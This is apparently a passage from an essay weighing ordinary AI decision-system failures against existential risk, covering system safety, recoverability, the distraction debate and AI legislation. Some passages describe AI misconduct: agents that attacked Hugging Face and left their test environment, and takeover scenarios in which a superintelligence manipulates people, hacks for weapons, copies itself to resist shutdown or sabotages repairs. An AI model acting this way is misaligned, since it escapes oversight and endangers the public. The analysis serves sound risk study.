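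## Whether failures can be corrected before they become fatal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and changed how it trains its models. It could do this because the damage was limited and people were still in charge. Most engineering has improved this way, as people survived failures and studied them, and those who hold the infrastructure view expect the same of AI. Those who make the agentic case predict a failure that leaves nobody able to correct anything. The chance of recovery therefore depends partly on the size of the failure, because the largest failures also destroy the means of repair.

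High-pressure steam engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. Engineers knew a lot about engines but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it, so the safety devices they added did not work. Explosions became much rarer only well after the middle of the century, once people understood boilers. Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, treats this history as a warning about software. A discovery took about 30 years to become a product early in the twentieth century but only two or three by the time she was writing, which left little time to learn from one technology before the next arrived. *System safety* (2018) lists this "reduced ability to learn from experience" among her reasons for her approach. She also argues that as single accidents become more destructive, engineers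 must work harder to prevent the first one.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers need 20 accidents to understand a new technology. If each accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving all 20. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, humanity's chance of surviving falls to 12%. Jordan expects AI accidents to resemble bridge collapses, which engineers can study and learn from afterward. People who fear superintelligence doubt this, because a capable adversary would try to stop people from correcting it.

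### Safety as control

Jordan calls safety a property of the whole system, and Leveson has a theory of what that means. One of her examples is a computer that controlled a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

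Every part worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. In Leveson's theory, accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that keep the interactions between parts safe. Here the missing constraint was that the reactor must have enough cooling water whenever it contains catalyst. Engineers can measure how reliable a valve is, but she considers it meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in.

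In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) applies this theory to AI. The person or program controlling a system needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to change what the system does, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Dobbe finds all four missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on a program's risk scores. The scores used illegitimate information about the families, and the system did not track how accusations affected them. Many fell deep into debt, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the families' finances and health in their model, they could have written constraints against unjustified accusations, such as a proper way to appeal.

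If a misaligned AI system evaded its operators, Leveson's theory would correctly describe the result as a loss of control, but the theory does not show that people could keep control of a system that plans around the constraints they set.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) goes further than Jordan and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Engineers can list a reactor's dangerous states because they know what the reactor is for, but nobody can list them for a model that anyone may use for anything. If he is right, governments have a reason to restrict the most general models, whether or not those models ever pursue goals of their own.

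### Warnings that nobody acted on

An accident helps prevent later ones only if the organisation is willing to learn from it. Leveson describes how safety margins wear away when managers are under pressure to cut costs. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers switched off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce, and in 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people. A similar leak the year before had done far less damage, but the company had not made the plant safe afterwards.

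*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that somebody usually knew about the hazard before such disasters, even though people often call them freak accidents. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department, for example, ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later, rising rates helped cause the run that destroyed the bank. At OpenAI, too, one team had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before the July attack.

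Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems. But they do not argue that people could correct a system that resisted correction, so they sidestep the existential-risk case. Their evidence even gives that case some support. If banks and chemical companies ignore warnings about hazards they understand, AI companies may do the same with hazards they do not understand.

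### Accidents that no design prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, concluded that certain systems will have accidents however they are designed. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also *tightly coupled*, so a change in one part rapidly changes others. Extra safety devices may make things worse because they add parts. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be extremely serious.

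Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's argument but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They object that he considered only redundancy as a remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material or loosen the coupling between parts of a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller who makes a mistake has time to correct it. Engineers can also limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

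Software companies can also loosen coupling by releasing updates in stages. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the company had first sent the update to one computer in a hundred and waited a few hours, the update would have crashed about 85,000. The five-second trading halt that helped end the 2010 flash crash also loosened coupling.

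However, companies often choose tight coupling because it is faster and cheaper, and engineers who design a safer system cannot make a company buy it. A low accident rate is also only good enough if people can survive the accidents. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year adds up to nearly 10% over a century. A country might accept that risk from a chemical plant in exchange for fertiliser and medicine, but Perrow's advice not to build the system is much harder to dismiss if the accident would kill everyone.

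### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have time to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the whole process to take decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

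Slow adoption makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose a medical program has a fault that takes two years to discover. If 20 hospitals a year adopt the program, 40 will have it by then, compared with 1,000 if 500 a year adopt it. Jordan's ultrasound story would have ended better if clinics had switched to the sharper machine gradually and compared results.

Slow adoption protects only against harm that spreads through adoption. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research long before hospitals adopt it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes several of the essay's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of the essay's predictions about how well AI can forecast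 events and persuade people have already failed or soon will. Hospitals and governments might still adopt AI slowly if those predictions fail, but an AI that persuades better than people could speed up its own adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor present their scenario as the median outcome and do not give probabilities. A median is little help in judging catastrophic risk, because an unlikely catastrophe can still justify precautions, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses don't burn down in any given year.

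Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience* as a kind of insurance, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm without having to know in advance what will cause it. Marchant and Stevens make the same case for new technologies in general in *Resilience*, arguing that people cannot predict realistic risks early enough to use the usual methods of risk analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

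In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with a third researcher, Rishi Bommasani, and announced a nonprofit to study it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow this down. The three researchers think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, see the power but overlook the obstacles, while defenders of existing institutions do the reverse. They want to take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but trials would still take years, so they would study how to make trials faster.

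The new statement gives more weight to rapid progress. It predicts that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly and describes AI automating AI research as a serious possibility, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the group's first tests. It treats alignment as one defence among many and calls resilience the most neglected. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, in which he answered the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) also acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. The proposal is sensible, but people cannot rely on resilience while it has so little funding.

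### Chances to stop

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs three arguments that critics often make in the press, two of which concern whether people could prevent a catastrophe. In one of these, the *checkpoints for intervention* argument, critics accept that a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with human values. They say that before it could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. People could stop at any of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people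 for power and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, gain weapons by hacking and keep backup copies of itself in case someone switched it off. They infer most of this from the definition of superintelligence, which makes it better than people at planning and persuasion. The definition does not establish how much those skills would achieve from a weak starting position, or how soon such a system could do without people to run power stations. Their argument is also weaker for systems that fall short of superintelligence, such as the July agents, which people did stop.

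They find the first checkpoint, deciding whether to build a superintelligence, more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. The record has improved slightly since then, because OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the July attack. Recognising the danger is still difficult. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research, but could not say so with confidence.

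Having many checkpoints is reassuring only if they fail independently. Suppose there are five, and people have an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each one. If the failures are independent, the system gets past all five about once in 3,000 times. But if every failure comes from the same mistaken belief that the system is safe, the checkpoints all fail together, and the system gets past them one time in five.

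### The argument from human frailty

The *human frailty* argument is closer to Jordan's view of the Hugging Face incident. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in five steps:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They can therefore reduce the risk in this way.
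4. They already have other good reasons to do so.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues object most strongly to the fifth step, since people can work on both failing decision systems and misaligned superintelligence. They may even have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a company that wants to prevent careless testing has to know what a model might do in a careless test.

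They also question the first step, because researchers who work separately might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could count this failure to coordinate as a human failing too, but by that standard every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the step is no longer specific to AI.

People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one of these leading experts must be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to get its response right. They take this claim from earlier writers and do not argue for it, so it cannot persuade someone who expects many smaller failures first. The ignored warnings at Bhopal and elsewhere are better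 evidence that fixing human failings would not be enough.

### A cascade with no end

Could failing systems cause an unrecoverable catastrophe without any adversary? The accumulative hypothesis says that they could. Every cascade stops eventually, if only because nothing is left to break, so what matters is whether people can then rebuild. A simple model of repair shows what would have to go wrong:

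monthly change in w = b × w × (1 − w) − a × w

Here w is the share of infrastructure that works, a is the share of working parts that break each month, and b measures how quickly working parts can repair broken ones. With a at 2% and b at 10%, the system settles at 80% of its parts working. Even if a disaster leaves only 1% working, that share grows by about 8% a month at first and eventually returns to 80%. Recovery fails only if parts break at least as fast as working parts can repair them (a ≥ b).

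But repairs often need several things at once. For example, a power station needs fuel deliveries, and fuel pumps need electricity. If each repair needs two kinds of working part, the repair term becomes b × w² × (1 − w). With the same numbers, a system with more than about 28% of its parts working recovers to about 72%. Below that, it declines towards nothing. A modern economy that depends on thousands of specialised suppliers may well have a threshold of this kind, though nobody knows where it is.

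For a collapse to be permanent, several other things would also have to be true:

- *Redundancy* would have to fail everywhere. Germany and Japan rebuilt their ruined cities after 1945, but with help from countries that still had working factories. A permanent collapse could leave no such country.
- *Power* would have to stay off. Engineers can restart a dead grid from stations that need no outside electricity, such as many hydroelectric dams. They would have to lack those stations, the staff to run them or the means to replace damaged equipment. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace.
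- *Food* would have to run out before farming recovered. The world's grain stocks usually cover three or four months of consumption, so a long breakdown of transport and fertiliser production could cause a terrible famine. For extinction, farming and fishing would also have to fail in places that barely depend on modern supplies.
- *Government* would have to fail down to the level of towns that can ration food and guard a well, or the surviving governments would have to fight each other instead of rebuilding.

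About a billion people lived without electricity in 1800. A collapse to that level could kill seven billion people and still leave survivors with books, tools and scrap metal. The loss would be permanent only if something, such as a ruined climate or repeated wars, kept them from rebuilding for centuries. A cascade of software failures that started a nuclear war might produce those conditions, but a failure of payment systems or hospital software would not.

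A misaligned AI could make recovery impossible with less initial damage, because it could attack each repair. In the model, *a* would rise whenever people made progress. With gradual disempowerment, people might lose the authority to order repairs even though nothing had visibly broken. Systemic failure alone could be unrecoverable, but only if several unlikely conditions held at once. A misaligned AI would not need all of these conditions to be in place already, because it could create the missing ones, but this argument depends on disputed premises about AI.

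### Comparing expected deaths

Recovery matters so much because an unrecoverable catastrophe can outweigh a great many ordinary failures, even at a very low probability. *Expected deaths* are the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability. Nobody has counted how many people failing decision systems kill, so suppose it is 1,000 a year. Over ten years that makes 10,000. The chance of eight billion deaths in the same decade that gives the same expected number is

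10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million.

| Deaths a year from failing systems | Deaths in ten years | Chance of eight billion deaths with the same expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 in 800 |

Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade corresponds to 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent widens the gap.

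By the same calculation, a 1 in 800,000 chance that failing systems kill everyone within the decade would add as many expected deaths as all their ordinary failures in the first row. Defenders of the infrastructure view therefore have their own reasons to care about the worst case. The calculation doesn't include harms other than death, such as Robodebt's false debts, and it doesn't show which danger people can do most to reduce.

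### Can tiny probabilities decide everything?

Many people distrust this arithmetic because anyone can invent a small probability. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy humanity unless you hand over your wallet. If you put the chance that he can do it at one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and you should apparently pay. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A critic of AI safety could also invent a probability and suggest that banning advanced AI has a one in a million chance of preventing the cure for a plague that would otherwise end humanity.

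No track record is long enough to confirm such figures. If an event has never happened in n comparable trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1.25 in a million per decade would therefore take about 2.4 million comparable decades without one.

Defenders of the agentic case can reply that their estimates are not tiny. Even a hundredth of Hubinger's 10% is a 0.1% chance, which means eight million expected deaths, 800 times as many as in the first row of the table. This reply is persuasive only to people who give such estimates some weight, and Hubinger offered his as a personal belief.

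They can also point out that a very low estimate needs as much evidence as a high one. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often assume or assert that a failure is improbable and then ignore it. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Anyone who relies on the chance of an AI takeover being below 1 in 800,000 is making a bolder claim than the managers did.

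In Leveson's tradition, people can act without agreeing on how probable a risk is. Dobbe draws on her work to argue that probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk. A company can instead decide which states its systems must never enter, such as an agent running on computers the company does not control, and then check who would notice and who could stop it. That check might have revealed before July that OpenAI's monitoring was off. But a government deciding how to divide its money between benefits software and AI safety would still need some comparison of the two risks.

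A rough range may be enough for that comparison. If the chance of extinction this decade is known only to lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the expected death toll is still at least 800,000, well above 10,000. Someone who considers superintelligence impossible will reject the whole range, but that disagreement is mainly about what AI can become, not about small probabilities.

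## Whether talk of extinction distracts from ordinary failures

Some critics of the existential-risk case argue that talk of extinction already draws too much attention away from other problems. A government has to divide its attention, as well as its money, between benefits software and AI safety, and newspapers, foundations and students choosing a career also have limited attention. This *distraction argument* concerns the effect of such talk on other work, and does not dispute any of the five premises of the agentic case.

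### The charge

Jordan told Cerf that the dominance of superintelligence talk is "very, very harmful" for technological development, young people and the mindset of countries. He described young employees of AI companies who trade grand ideas but never learned the discipline of building products for real people. He called the companies' requests for regulation "theater", because they ask governments to slow them down while hoping to control the rules. He also expects that once the companies have shareholders, they will be able to excuse a missed quarterly target by saying they were busy saving humanity. Jordan is a well-placed observer, but he was giving his impressions rather than measurements.

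Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Together these make a serious charge. A minister who spends the morning discussing rogue machines with chief executives has less time for families whom a benefits program has wrongly accused, and the executives run the companies she is supposed to regulate.

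*Nature and the machines* replies that such an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong. In its closing lines, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial asks for discussion of "actual risks", but the dispute is over whether extinction is one. Any attention it takes from benefits software is wasted if its probability is negligible, but moving some attention is sensible if the probability is one in ten. Proof that attention had moved would show that the two concerns compete, but not that anyone had made a mistake.

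### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
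- It leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. As evidence that companies still worry about present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's decision in 2024 to switch off an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Among politicians, California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed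 one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The last two points are now dated, because senior people at AI companies warn of extinction in public and California has adopted a law on frontier models, the most capable ones. The objection about causes has held up better, since anyone who blames talk of extinction for these effects still has to show that they would not have happened without it. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

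The second premise assumes that attention is fixed. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 20 days a year on hearings about AI, all of them on ordinary failures. Fear of extinction persuades it to add 15 days, and it devotes 12 of the 35 to superintelligence. The time spent on ordinary failures rises from 20 days to 23, but its share of the total falls from 100% to 66%. The committee therefore seems distracted only to a critic who measures attention by share rather than by days. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A team worried about present harm may want to remove biased and abusive text from its training data, which may do little to reduce existential risk.

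### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence on the distraction argument concerns whether talk of extinction distracts the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their subject would differ between groups.

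Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
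| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that do not exist would produce three or four false alarms, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Both results for existential harm and the +0.18 result for immediate harm remained significant.

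Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. It did not reappear in the larger third study, where the reported figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Participants in that study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

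So a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software. But participants rated each danger separately and could rate both as serious, whereas a minister has to divide limited time between them. Critics also worry about the effect of years of coverage, and participants read only five headlines on a single occasion. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went much further, saying the study showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

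A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is more cautious about the result. It counts the study as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

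Talk of extinction may also hinder the people who fear it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such talk has not produced lasting public pressure for AI governance, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, a campaign for strict limits on superintelligence might win more support by talking about unemployment.

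### Researchers and money

Evidence about talent is harder to interpret. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category.

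Roytburg and Miller's evidence shows that ethics and safety research are separate, but not that safety draws people away from ethics. Cardiologists and dentists also rarely write papers together, and that isn't evidence that cardiology takes talent from dentistry. Roytburg and Miller would have needed to find people who moved from ethics to safety, or students who would have chosen ethics if they had never heard of superintelligence. The two fields are about the same size, so safety has not driven ethics out of these conferences, but ethics might have grown faster without it.

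Their categories, ethics and safety, also don't match the two sides of this dispute. The safety keywords draw on a research agenda that includes distribution shift, so a paper on Jordan's ultrasound problem could well count as safety. Someone who moved from ethics to safety might therefore have moved closer to the infrastructure view.

A narrow definition of "AI safety" could displace work on present harm even if nobody intends it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if the term covered only catastrophes from future systems. Projects on present harm would automatically become lower priorities, and governments consulting on "AI safety" would leave out the people who understand such harm. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules. The paper presents this as a danger to avoid and does not claim that it has already happened everywhere.

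Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money as concern about extinction grew. In 2021, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after extinction had become front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. One grant cannot show what the foundation would have given if extinction had drawn less attention, and funding can take years to change after funders' interests do.

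### Two kinds of law

Legislation offers the most tempting evidence for distraction, because rules for frontier models have recently advanced while rules for automated decisions have stalled.

Illinois has the newest frontier AI law, which builds on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere.

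In 2024, Colorado passed a law on automated decisions that imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with one that drops both requirements (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

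The European Union has also postponed its main duties for high-risk AI.

| Rules | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier models | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Automated decisions | Repealed before it took effect |
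| Colorado, 2026 act | Automated decisions | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Hiring, credit, welfare and others | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Medical devices and others | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The order of events does not show that one set of laws held back the other. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union postponed the rules because technical standards were late, member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised costs. In Colorado, critics had attacked the old law's broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, Byte Back (2026) reports. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional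 guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups.

Extinction does not appear among these reasons. This is only weak evidence that talk of extinction did not distract legislators, because they would be unlikely to admit in a law that they had been distracted. But the cost of compliance explains the pattern at least as well as distraction does. Frontier laws apply to a handful of very large companies and mostly require them to publish, report and submit to audits. A law on automated decisions affects banks, employers, landlords and hospitals, so many more organisations have a reason to fight it. A proper test for distraction would compare states that debated frontier bills with similar states that did not, and check whether the first group weakened its rules on automated decisions more often.

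In the same regulation, European lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which are present harms with visible victims. Bad inference is less likely to get lawmakers' attention, with or without talk of extinction, because its victims often never find out about it.

The European delay includes an exemption that should worry defenders of the infrastructure view more than the new dates. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. In Jordan's story, however, the British figure became wrong because the scanner changed. A program for reading scans could likewise stay exempt for years while hospitals replace the machines that supply its images. The exemption is narrower for systems used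 by public authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists a deadline of August 2030 for them.

### Which remedies both sides can share

The two sides would compete less if they wanted the same measures. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that fixing AI's present problems could also help prevent extinction, though this is true of only some remedies.

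| Remedy | Use against failing decision systems | Use against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Links a clinic's rising diagnoses to its new scanner | Reveals agents that leave their test environment |
| Outside audits | Check a seller's claims about accuracy | Check a developer's claims about safety |
| Monitoring after release | Shows when patients no longer resemble the old data | Shows when agents behave differently than in tests |
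| Honest uncertainty | Warns parents that "1 in 20" may not apply to them | Warns staff that good behaviour in tests may not last |
| Provenance records | Show where a figure came from | Little |
| Market design | Allocates roads or computing time using what people know | Little, unless the AI has reason to keep its bargains |
| Validation at each site | Finds hospitals where a program fails | Little |
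| Limits on how fast capability grows | Little | Give researchers time to find and fix wrong goals |

The first four serve both views. Provenance, market design and local validation mainly serve the infrastructure view, and limits on capability mainly serve the existential-risk case. These groups overlap somewhat. For example, better provenance might also have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

A remedy that both sides support can still serve only one side's concerns, depending on how a law defines it. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both sides should welcome that independence. But these auditors examine the risks of large developers' frontier models, so they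 would not have discovered that Epic's sepsis program performed poorly in Michigan. Colorado's new law, by contrast, makes developers document the kinds of data they trained on and their systems' known limitations, which is a modest form of provenance, but it does not address whether a model might try to deceive the people who test it.

The two sides could agree on wider definitions without giving up much. A single office could collect reports of both odd diagnoses at a clinic and runaway agents at a laboratory. Analysts who learned to spot ignored warnings in one field could look for them in the other.

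The disagreement affects policy when the remedies need the same experts. Suppose a government can pay for 1,000 days of expert work a year. Running the reporting office takes 200 days, auditing a frontier model takes 200, and validating a medical program at one hospital takes ten. The 800 days left after running the office are enough to audit four models or check 80 hospitals. Each audit means 20 fewer hospitals checked, so officials have to decide which danger matters more, or at least which kind of check is more likely to find something they can fix.

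Limits on capability divide the two sides more deeply. Suppose a law makes developers wait 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. People who expect misaligned superintelligence would see 90 days in which to find a dangerous flaw. Jordan would see a delay that does not help a benefits office running a ten-year-old program and may keep a better diagnostic tool from patients for three months. Those patients would wait for no benefit if he is right about superintelligence, but if he is wrong, no amount of checking hospitals would make up for the missing limit. A bigger budget could end the competition for auditors by letting the government check both models and hospitals, but it could not settle this argument, because a developer cannot both wait and go ahead.
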